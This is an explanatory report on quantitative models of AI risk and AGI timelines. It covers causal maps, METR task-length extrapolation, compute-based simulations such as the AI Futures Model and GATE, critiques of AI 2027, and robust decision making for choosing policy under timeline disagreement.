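This choice contributes to a strange result in the model. Carlsmith's own estimates imply a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, but when the builders replace each of his six estimates with a wide range around it, the median risk falls to about 0.75 per cent. If the six estimates always rose and fell together, the median would stay at 5 per cent. The result also depends on how the argument is framed. If survival instead required six things to go right, greater uncertainty would make catastrophe look more likely.

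The builders call the effect an illusion, because the average risk hardly changes in either case and most decisions depend on the average. They think people should be uncertain about which framing is right, and would like to compare detailed models of both kinds, but so far they have built only one.

### The labour of filling in the numbers

A node that depends on n yes-or-no questions needs 2ⁿ conditional probabilities. The example with Clara and Tom needed four, but a node with five inputs needs 32 and one with ten needs 1,024. Modellers can use formulas to avoid asking for every number, but each formula adds an assumption that somebody may reject.

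Choosing whom to ask is also hard. The elicitation post suggests machine learning researchers for some questions and cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists for others, but notes that a field's leading researchers have the least time to spare. Those who know a subject best may also not be the best forecasters. The team thought the conceptual map might prove more valuable than any numbers it collected. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full set of outside experts' estimates for the map.

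The builders of the 2023 model think the effort can be worthwhile, and cite a dispute over how to remove oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades. A model focused their discussion on specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan that California then wrote into law. The case is encouraging, but the builders advocate the method, and the organisations were deciding what to do with platforms that already existed. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on turning people's informal beliefs into models, puts emerging technologies in the hardest class of forecasting problems, because experts disagree about how causes work as well as about probabilities.

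### Later work, including maps made with AI

Language models may reduce the labour of building causal maps. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, presents AMTAIR, a successor to MTAIR that extracts a map from a written argument. In the design chapter, *AMTAIR*, a language model first identifies which claims influence which and then adds the probabilities in a second stage. A person can check the structure between the two stages.

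If this works reliably, researchers could make a separate map for each author instead of having everyone share one. Ines could have her own table, and comparing her map with Clara's would show that they agree about the inputs but disagree about the table. In the *Discussion* chapter, Meyer also suggests ways to handle dependence, such as adding a node for a hidden common cause or calculating the result under several assumptions about how closely two factors are related.

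The numbers still need checking. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, another chapter of the thesis, Meyer lists six probabilities for Carlsmith's argument and gives the total risk as about 5 per cent, but the six multiply to 6.4 per cent. Many authors never state all the conditional probabilities that their argument implies. If a language model fills the gaps, the completed map may include beliefs that the author does not hold.

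Other researchers have chosen narrower subjects. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* presents nine probabilistic models of cyberattacks that use AI, inspired by methods that American regulators began applying to nuclear reactors in 1975. Cyberattacks happen often enough for people to check parts of these models, whereas nobody can check the final outcomes in MTAIR's map. One commenter expected that cybersecurity experts would estimate the damage better if someone described a new AI system's abilities and asked them directly. That approach may be better if a government only wants an estimate, but it would not explain why two experts disagree.

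## Simulation models of when AI arrives and what follows

Unlike a causal map, a simulation model can show AI speeding up the research that produces better AI, because it calculates the future in small time steps and uses the results of each step in the next. The modeller writes equations for how computing power, software and research affect one another, chooses a range for each uncertain number, and runs the equations thousands of times with different numbers from those ranges. Each run produces an arrival date and a path afterwards, and the runs together form a probability distribution. Modellers disagree about both the numbers and the equations, but the spread of dates from a single model reflects only uncertainty about the numbers.

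### A model with three inputs

The simplest timeline model extends METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR expresses the length of a task as the time a skilled person would need for it. If this length keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until AI reaches a target is

time = doubling period × log₂(target task length / present length)

where log₂ gives the number of doublings still to go.

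Take an invented case in which AI can now do 16-hour tasks. Nadia thinks the length doubles every 4 months, and that AI could replace programmers once it can do 167-hour tasks, about a month of work. Her target is 3.4 doublings away, so she expects to wait 13.5 months. Karl thinks each doubling takes 7 months and sets the target at 20,000 hours, or ten working years. That is 10.3 doublings away, a wait of 72 months. Swapping their inputs shows where the gap comes from:

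| Months to wait | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 167-hour target | 13.5 | 24 |
| 20,000-hour target | 41 | 72 |

Using Karl's target instead of Nadia's triples her wait, while using his longer doubling time makes it only 1.75 times as long. They should therefore argue mainly about the target, which is also harder to check. METR can measure how fast task lengths grow, but no measurement shows what length is enough to replace programmers. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite length would be enough.

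With other numbers, the speed of doubling can matter more than the target. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his doubling period from 5.5 months to 4 and his target from three years of work to one. Starting from tasks of about three hours, the formula gives a wait of 60 months with his old inputs and 38 with his new ones. The faster doubling alone would shorten the wait by 16 months, and the lower target alone by about 9.

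To represent both Nadia and Karl, a modeller might draw each of the two inputs separately, with an even chance of using Nadia's value or Karl's. All four waits in the table would then be equally likely, and half the runs would give 24 or 41 months, which neither Nadia nor Karl expects. If the modeller kept each person's inputs together, every run would give either 13.5 or 72 months. A model can therefore blur a disagreement, much as averaging survey answers does, unless the modeller records which beliefs go together.

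The formula also assumes a constant doubling period. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that if computing power grows half as fast, task lengths will too, which would turn Nadia's 4 months into 8. More elaborate models estimate the rate of progress from its causes.

### From biological anchors to GATE

Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 used the human brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system. Earlier forecasters, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, had asked when computers would match the number of operations a brain performs. Cotra instead considered the cost of training a system like the brain, and allowed for better algorithms that would reduce it. The central quantity in this approach is effective compute:

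E(t) = C(t) × S(t)

Here C is the computing power used in the largest training run, which depends on hardware prices and spending, and S is software efficiency relative to a base year. If training runs grow a hundredfold and software becomes ten times as efficient, effective compute, E, grows a thousandfold. AI arrives when E reaches the required amount. Since nobody knows that amount, the model uses a probability distribution for it, and the chance of arrival by year t is the chance that the requirement is no larger than E(t). Cotra's median was about 2050, and Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* notes that a later update moved it to about 2040.

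In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improved at steady rates, so AI could not speed up its own development. Tom Davidson made that possible in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He kept the idea of a training requirement, but let AI gradually take over the economy's tasks and contribute to research as it did so. He forecast that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do them all.

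Davidson's model borrows from economists' theories of growth, in which research becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. A common way to write this for software is

S′ = R × S^(1−β)

where S′ is the speed at which software efficiency rises, R is research output and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R / S^β. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency means that researchers need 41 per cent more research output just to keep growth at the same rate. Progress speeds up if the better software adds more than that to research, and slows down if it adds less and nothing else fills the gap. Believers in a rapid takeoff and people who expect bottlenecks disagree about which of these will happen.

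Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, uses the same kind of training requirement and a similar research loop, but also models the wider economy. AI that automates work raises output, and investors can put part of the extra output into more chips and research. Users can change inputs such as the computing power needed for full automation. With its median inputs, GATE projects AGI in 2034, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

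GATE's economic loop makes it useful for someone who thinks AI spending depends on AI earning money. If automation adds little output in the model, less is available to invest and AI develops more slowly. In the AI Futures Project's model, users enter the growth of computing power as a separate forecast, so a person who expects investors to lose patience has to lower that forecast.

### titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model

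The timelines model behind *AI 2027* extended METR's trend in task lengths but allowed growth to be faster than exponential. In Eli Lifland's version, the median inputs gave a superhuman coder in September 2028 with exponential growth and in January 2027 with faster growth.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which Lifland had checked for factual errors. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, says that much of the criticism concerned the faster-than-exponential curve. The response's author had also distrusted the curve and had set its probability close to zero when trying out the code.

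The mathematics shows why this curve deserves suspicion. Suppose each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, then N doublings take

D × (1 − 0.9^N) / 0.1

months, which is always less than 10D. With Karl's 7-month first doubling, AI would reach his 20,000-hour target in 46 months instead of 72, and would be able to do tasks of any length at all within 70 months. Nadia's wait would fall only from 13.5 months to 12. Choosing the curve therefore removes most of Karl's disagreement with Nadia before either of them has produced any evidence about the target.

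The AI Futures Project's reason for the curve is that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the measured length must at some point shoot up towards infinity. This argument makes some upward bend plausible, but does not show that the bend has begun or how sharp it is.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo that titotal had found a few mistakes, which they would mostly fix, and awarded a $500 bounty. He did not think the criticisms overturned the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first he also doubted that the criticisms would move the median much, but later added that they plausibly could. He and his colleagues called their timelines model the "least bad" available. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical justification or to fit existing data before anyone based decisions on it, and the least bad model could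 still fail that test. An official can also plan for several dates without relying on any model.

The replacement, published in December 2025, moved the median-input date for a superhuman coder to December 2031. That is almost five years later than the old result with the bending curve. The AI Futures Project breaks down the change as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
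| New estimates, mostly of how task lengths grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The two-year item includes plain errors. The old model implicitly set β to zero, which means software never becomes harder to improve, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. The team says its views changed more because of improvements to the model than because of new data. This supports titotal's concern with how the model worked, since varying only the inputs would not have revealed the missing diminishing returns.

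### The AI Futures Model in 2026

The replacement, called the AI Futures Model, divides the future into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, ending at a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. In the third, AI that has taken over all AI research improves itself towards superintelligence. At each stage, AI's help raises research output, better software raises effective compute, and higher effective compute makes the AI more helpful. The supply of human staff and of computing power for experiments limits how fast this loop runs. Anyone can change the model's inputs on its public website.

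The original version used METR's task lengths to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August 2026 the team added two alternatives, AI company revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* illustrates the uplift method with a simple formula much like the one for Nadia and Karl. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to a twentyfold speedup. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

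5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months

which gives May 2028. The answer is sensitive to present uplift, which is hard to measure. Starting at 1.2, the top of the range that METR found, moves the date to May 2029, and starting at 1.04, the bottom, moves it to the spring of 2030.

In the full model, the three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but they acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

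Each author combined the methods with his own weights and then adjusted the result for things the model left out. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

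The forecasters' early dates fall within five months of one another, but their late dates are up to 40 years apart, which a single combined median would not show. They would probably agree that a government should prepare for an Automated Coder in 2027, but they could disagree about whether to plan for a world that still lacks one in 2040.

For takeoff, the main question is whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes faster than the last. If each doubling takes b times as long as the one before and b is less than 1, the total time for any number of doublings is less than D / (1 − b), where D is again the length of the first. In the *AI 2027* takeoff model, b was about 0.7, so the whole explosion fitted within roughly three times the length of its first doubling. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* reached this result by listing milestones from superhuman coder to superintelligence,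 estimating how long human researchers alone would need to get from each to the next, then shortening those times to account for AI's help.

The December 2025 model instead estimates b from how much better the best researchers' choices are than the typical researcher's, how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how fast ideas become harder to find. Counting only gains in research taste, each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last in the median case. But b was below 1 in 38 per cent of runs, and 17 per cent of runs were at least as explosive as the *AI 2027* model. Even where b is above 1, AI can reach superintelligence through growing supplies of computing power.

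Work on *AI 2040* led the team to start simulating the leading AI model's training run explicitly, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from many software improvements. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in its simulations. It also lets the team estimate what would happen if governments limited the computing power available for AI development, as the team's proposed deal between the US and China would require.

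### Disagreement about numbers and about equations

Expressing a disagreement as a model input is useful because anyone can change the input and see how the forecast changes. One input to the AI Futures Model sets whether each doubling of task length is easier or harder than the last. Changing it alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The shape of METR's trend therefore deserves more attention from planners than most of the model's other inputs.

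No slider can represent someone who rejects the equations. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, disagreed with several of them and built a rival with eight inputs instead of 33. Its equation for research output is

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, C is computing power, and α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute. Human researchers concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. If AI can do 99 per cent of tasks, each remaining task gets a hundred times as much human labour. But if α is 0.25, a value in keeping with Kwa's ranges, research output rises only about threefold, because experiments still need computing power.

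In Kwa's model, the automated fraction, f, can approach 100 per cent but never reach it. The AI Futures Model uses a curve with an upper limit of 105 per cent, so AI eventually automates all coding. Kwa's model also leaves out research taste and METR's task lengths. It still gives a median date of late 2032 for automating 99 per cent of AI research, and Kwa concluded that any reasonable timelines model would give superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it.

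Kwa's result shows that the early dates do not depend on every detail of the larger model, but it is weaker evidence that the dates are right. Kwa built his model in about 15 hours, based it on the AI Futures Model and took many inputs from educated guesses in other timelines models. Both models also assume that more effective compute will give AI the ability to do AI research. Yann LeCun disputes that assumption and argues that AI needs a different design, which neither model would represent even with every input set to its most pessimistic value.

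A wide distribution can therefore give the misleading impression that a model has covered everything, even though every run assumes that the modeller's equations are true. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI, so they leave out a pause or new regulation. The project's general-capability milestones are rough estimates, and its model includes little about how quickly firms adopt the technology. Someone who expects AGI soon but thinks the economy will change slowly could accept all the forecast dates and still reject a policy based on them.

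The forecasters adjust the model's results to try to account for what it leaves out. In December 2025, the model gave a 90 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by 2062 with Lifland's inputs, but he moved the date to 2085. Such adjustments are sensible, but they are judgements, and another forecaster could make a much larger one using the same model.

### Multiplying ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used a very different structure and reached one of the lowest published estimates. They multiplied the probabilities of ten events, with each probability conditional on the earlier events. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale.

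| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
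| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The first five steps multiply to about 1.1 per cent, and the five possible derailments reduce this by just over 60 per cent, to 0.4 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend theirs by arguing that its steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI and that they accounted for the connections between steps. For example, they assume that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's world, but would also face a higher risk of war.

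Both defences are open to dispute. Learning faster than humans may not be necessary, because an AI system that took years to learn a job might still transform the economy if its owner could copy it a million times. Removing that step raises the result to 1 per cent. The connections between the steps could also be stronger than the essay assumes. Once AI can do most intellectual work, it could help design cheaper chips, better robots and faster training. If that raised the second, fourth and fifth probabilities to 80 per cent and the third to 50, the result would be about 6 per cent. That is fourteen times the essay's figure, but still below the 10 per cent that the essay describes as difficult to exceed.

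The 0.4 per cent estimate differs from the AI Futures Project's forecasts partly because the two are forecasting different things. An Automated Coder needs neither capable robots nor a massive expansion of electricity supply. If it needed only the essay's first two steps and no derailment, its probability by 2043 would be about 9 per cent on the essay's numbers. The rest of the gap is a disagreement about AI. Simulation models can represent some of that disagreement better than a chain of steps can, because they can include how AI's partial success at one task speeds up the others before any step is complete.

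### The record up to late 2026

None of the models' long-range dates has arrived, so researchers can check only their inputs and early predictions. The older models have done poorly on these checks. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and the newer data moves his model's median for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s. His framework has held up better than its inputs. Cotra's view has also moved a long way from 2050. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that simple extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds.

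The AI Futures Project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, because Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. That judgement is premature while the date is still in the future. Moravec's 1988 prediction that AGI would arrive in 2010 also counts against it.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario's early figures. They had predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. Their prediction for the leading company's annual revenue was $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Overall, they judged that measurable progress had been 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. By August 2026 the estimate was 70 to 90 per cent.

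An error in the published graph complicated the check on task lengths. The graph did not show a real output of the April 2025 model. Task lengths actually grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the model, but only two-thirds as fast as the graph's curve. Readers who relied on the graph would therefore have concluded that the model was badly wrong, even though running the code would have shown it was close.

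Forecasts from the newer model have since changed a lot. Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2032 in December 2025 to mid-2030 in April 2026 and January 2030 in August. By November he and his colleagues thought even the Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Large revisions can be the right response to surprising evidence, but the August model had put the chance of the AI-driven speedup that the team inferred from METR's report on Anthropic at less than 4 per cent.

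That evidence is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. If the true figure is 1.4 and AI causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI contributes roughly a 1.3-fold speedup (1.4^0.8), well below the 1.7 that was unexpected under the model.

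In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
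| Extension of the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date needs the most caution because very few of the August runs had a speedup that large, so the result depends on the model's most extreme inputs. If the speedup came from something the equations leave out, those runs match the evidence for the wrong reason and may be a poor guide to the following months. The dates are later when the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about where their model had gone wrong.

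In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models the way other researchers test climate models. So far the AI Futures Project has done most of the grading of its own work, though it publishes enough detail for critics such as titotal to find mistakes. Independent testers would still have almost no data on the most important part, the equations for how automated research feeds back into progress. Kwa thinks it is probably impossible to test his model on the years before 2026, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. The February 2027 date will provide an early test of the equations.

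## Choosing policies without agreeing on a date

Experts remain far apart on when advanced AI will arrive, even after surveys, debates, causal maps and simulation models, and some decisions cannot wait until they agree. Robust decision making (RDM), which RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, tests policies across many simulated futures to find where each one fails, without first agreeing on probabilities. In a conventional analysis, experts settle on a best estimate of the future and look for the policy that suits it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes RDM as running the analysis backward, starting with a plan and looking at how it performs under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions.

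### The procedure

For the European computing centres, an RDM study would go roughly as follows:

1. List the policies, uncertainties, relationships and measures. The policies might be to build now, to buy land now and build later, or to rent computing power from American companies. The uncertainties include AGI's arrival date, chip prices and American export rules. The relationships are equations that turn a policy and a set of assumptions into results. The measures are what people care about, such as cost or dependence on foreign suppliers, and governments with different priorities can each have their own.
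2. Simulate many futures. A computer picks hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain values and runs every policy in each. The combinations should cover the whole plausible range, including values that most people think unlikely.
3. Find where a policy fails. Analysts call this scenario discovery.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those failures.
5. Repeat, until the negotiators can accept the weaknesses that remain or can see what it would cost to remove them.

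The usual tool for the third step is the Patient Rule Induction Method. Suppose the "build now" policy fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. The method starts with a box that contains all 1,000. It then repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, such as the 5 per cent of futures with the cheapest chips, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. The method is called "patient" because each slice is thin, so one poor cut has little effect.

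The final box might contain the futures in which the US restricts chip exports before the centres open and chip prices more than double. If it holds 180 futures and the policy fails in 150 of them, 83 per cent of the futures in the box are failures, and the box covers 75 per cent of all the failures. A smaller box would usually raise the first figure and lower the second, so analysts have to choose a balance between the two.

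The description of the box is a scenario whose main features come from the simulation, whereas workshop participants choose the critical uncertainties before they test anything. In this example, the description does not include the arrival date of AGI, so a negotiator who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 could stop arguing about the date, at least for this policy, and discuss export rules instead. If it did include the date, they would learn which range of dates mattered.

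Probabilities can be added at the end. Suppose the negotiators add a contract to buy chips in advance, which costs €2 billion in every future and prevents a loss of €10 billion in the futures inside the box. The contract is worth signing if those futures have a combined probability above 20 per cent. People who put the probability at 30 and 70 per cent can therefore both vote for it, and only someone who puts it below 20 per cent has a reason to object.

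### A climate example

RAND says its researchers use RDM for water, energy and coastal planning. RAND's *Planning for an Uncertain Future* gives the example of the San Bernardino Valley Municipal Water District in California, where the method helped with decisions about water supply.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how the choice of method can change the answer. The researchers built 100 models of the climate and the economy from published components. The models differ in their assumptions about population and economic growth, the climate's response to emissions, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. The researchers found the best path of emission cuts for each model, then tested all 100 of these candidate policies in every model.

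For each of the 10,000 combinations, the researchers calculated regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. They then chose the policy whose largest regret was smallest, a rule called minimax regret. Under that policy, net carbon dioxide emissions reached zero by 2050. When they instead gave all 100 models equal probability and maximised the expected outcome, emissions reached zero nearly thirty years later.

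The difference arises because emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. The study found that most of this asymmetry came from the models' disagreements about future growth and emissions, and about whether warming slows economic growth permanently or only reduces output for a year, so these disagreements mattered most for the policy.

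Minimax regret gives a lot of weight to the worst case, so Rennels and colleagues also tried choosing the policy with the lowest average regret. The two policies were almost the same until 2050. The analysis still uses probabilities for the uncertain numbers within each model. It shows what the method recommends but doesn't test whether governments that follow such advice do better.

### Three policies and three arrival dates

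A table of losses shows how people with different AI timelines could use regret to choose a policy. The numbers are invented, and 100 represents the harm from facing AGI in 2028 with no preparation. A crash programme spends heavily immediately. A modest start hires a small team, secures land and grid connections, and expands if an agreed trigger occurs. Waiting means doing nothing until AGI is clearly close.

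| Loss if AGI arrives in | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Modest start with a trigger | 45 | 25 | 20 |
| Waiting | 100 | 50 | 5 |

The crash programme has the lowest loss for 2028, the modest start for 2035 and waiting for 2050. Subtracting the lowest loss in each column from every loss in that column gives the regrets. For 2028, 2035 and 2050 respectively, the regrets are 0, 5 and 35 for the crash programme; 25, 0 and 15 for the modest start; and 80, 25 and 0 for waiting.

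Sofia gives the three dates probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Henrik gives them 5, 25 and 70 per cent. Each can calculate an expected loss by multiplying the losses by the probabilities and adding the results. For Sofia and the crash programme, this is

0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 25

| | Crash programme | Modest start | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia's expected loss | 25 | 36.5 | 75.5 |
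| Henrik's expected loss | 36.5 | 22.5 | 21 |
| Largest regret | 35 | 25 | 80 |

Sofia prefers the crash programme and Henrik prefers to wait. Minimax regret picks the modest start, which is neither person's first choice.

The modest start is an unequal compromise, which averaging their dates would not have shown. By Henrik's own estimates, it is only 1.5 points worse than waiting, but for Sofia it is 11.5 points worse than the crash programme. Henrik's preference for waiting is also fragile, because he would prefer the modest start too if he moved just over two percentage points of probability from 2050 to 2028. Sofia would do better to argue for that small change than to convince him that AGI is probably close.

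### When people disagree about the losses

The table assumes that Sofia and Henrik agree on the losses, but they may not. Sarma and colleagues describe such a dispute. People who want to prioritise short timelines say that being unprepared could do severe harm, while preparing too early merely means paying sooner for expertise and testing facilities that would be useful anyway. The other side replies that premature rules can favour large companies, hold back open-source developers and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions never pursued, so officials may underrate these harms. An appeal to catastrophe can also justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

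Changing one number in the table can change the answer. If the modest start's loss in 2028 were above 55 instead of 45, its largest regret would exceed 35 and the rule would pick the crash programme. The loss could be that high if a small team took too long to expand.

Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy might think AGI would take years to do much harm. They might put the losses from waiting at 30 in 2028 and 27 in 2035, and the loss from the modest start in 2028 at 28. The largest regrets are then 35 for the crash programme, 15 for the modest start and 10 for waiting, so the rule favours waiting. Even with Sofia's early dates, the three policies have nearly equal expected losses, between 25 and 26.6.

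The disagreement then moves from dates to stakes, which is useful if people disagree more about the stakes, as Karger and colleagues found for long-run economic outcomes. But people can agree on the numbers in a loss table and still disagree about values. The 100 for an unprepared 2028 might combine lost jobs, a weaker Europe and a small chance of catastrophe, and two people could agree on the total for opposite reasons. RDM studies can keep these measures separate, so each person can see how a policy performs on the one they care about.

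### Adaptive pathways and triggers

A modest start with a trigger is a simple adaptive pathway, a plan that sets out several possible sequences of actions and what would make policymakers switch from one to another. Dutch flood planning works this way. Planners first estimate when each action will stop being enough. A dyke of a given height, for example, protects a town only until the sea has risen by a certain amount, so the town has to start raising the dyke early enough to finish before then.

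Whether a trigger is useful depends largely on how long it takes to act. Suppose the computing centres take four years to build from scratch, but 18 months once Europe has the land, permits and grid connections. If the trigger comes two years before AGI, a government that starts from scratch will finish two years after AGI, while one that has already made the modest start will finish six months before it.

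Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should lead officials to reconsider plans based on long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. METR's figure for February 2026, 12-hour tasks completed about half the time, gives a rough idea of how soon the first might happen. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take about 2.7 more doublings in task length. Models would get there in January 2027 if each doubling takes four months, and in September 2027 if each takes seven. A government that waited for this trigger before asking parliament for money might still be debating the budget when the systems arrived. The suggested trigger also doesn't specify how reliable the AI has to be, and a system that succeeds half the time may be far less reliable than a company would need.

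Warnings could also come too late because AI companies may first use their most capable systems internally, so outsiders might not see the trigger until months after it occurred. Sarma and colleagues want governments to have trusted access to advanced models before release, and companies to track how much of their own research AI does. They acknowledge that companies may be reluctant to share these figures with competitors or regulators.

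The loss table can show how reliable a trigger has to be. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028, and the modest start's loss is 25 if the trigger gives enough warning and 100 if it does not. With a probability q of enough warning, the expected loss is

25q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 75q

The table's figure of 45 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of enough warning. If that chance is below 60 per cent, the expected loss is above 55 and minimax regret favours the crash programme. Someone who distrusts triggers therefore has a reason to spend more now, even if they accept the rest of the table.

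An earlier trigger gives more warning but causes more false alarms. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed. Attaching small, reversible actions to early signs and expensive ones to later signs can reduce the harm from both mistakes. For example, the negotiators might reserve chips if task lengths rise, and start construction if there is evidence that AI is doing most AI research.

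Officials may also ignore a trigger when it comes. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests designed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They advise against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that start an automatic response, because people dispute what a threshold means and the right response depends on the circumstances. They would instead use the indicators to structure regular reviews. Reviews are more flexible, but they let people who disagreed about timelines reopen the argument.

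Mengesha proposes making the commitment harder to avoid. A public authority would keep a registry of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they would do in each. Each plan would name its trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. Organisations could post a bond and lose it if the trigger occurred and they did nothing. Companies have reasons to resist, because a published trigger limits their freedom to respond to competitors. The registry would still help governments discover problems before a crisis, such as two agencies each expecting the other to act first.

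### Attempts to apply the methods to AI

Proposals to use RDM for AI governance go back to at least 2023. The uncertainties they suggest considering include the speed of capability gains, the computing power that AGI needs and the number of secret laboratories. The policies to test include licences, audits and monitoring of the chip supply. An agent-based model, which simulates many actors following their own rules, could represent how companies, governments and the public interact. Measures of success might include safety, public trust, the pace of progress and compliance costs.

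These proposals describe what a study would contain but have no results. According to a 2026 proposal, computational exploratory modelling, which uses a model to explore many sets of assumptions, still had no known use in AI governance. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full RDM study of an AI policy, with simulated futures, a search for failures and a revised policy.

AI is harder to model than water because engineers can compare a reservoir model with decades of records, while there are no records of automated AI research or of governments responding to AGI. RDM partly addresses this by letting analysts run rival equations side by side, as Rennels and colleagues did with their climate models. Existing models of AI timelines could supply arrival dates and takeoff speeds, but they contain few of the policies a government might want to test. Even a large collection of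 models will omit any view that nobody has turned into equations. If many think tanks adopted the same software, they might also share its mistakes.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) is the closest application so far, though it uses people's ratings in place of a simulation. It starts from the problem that governments often prepare for the risks they consider most likely. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that spread without symptoms. The UK's national security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away, and much of the dispute about AI timelines concerns later dates.

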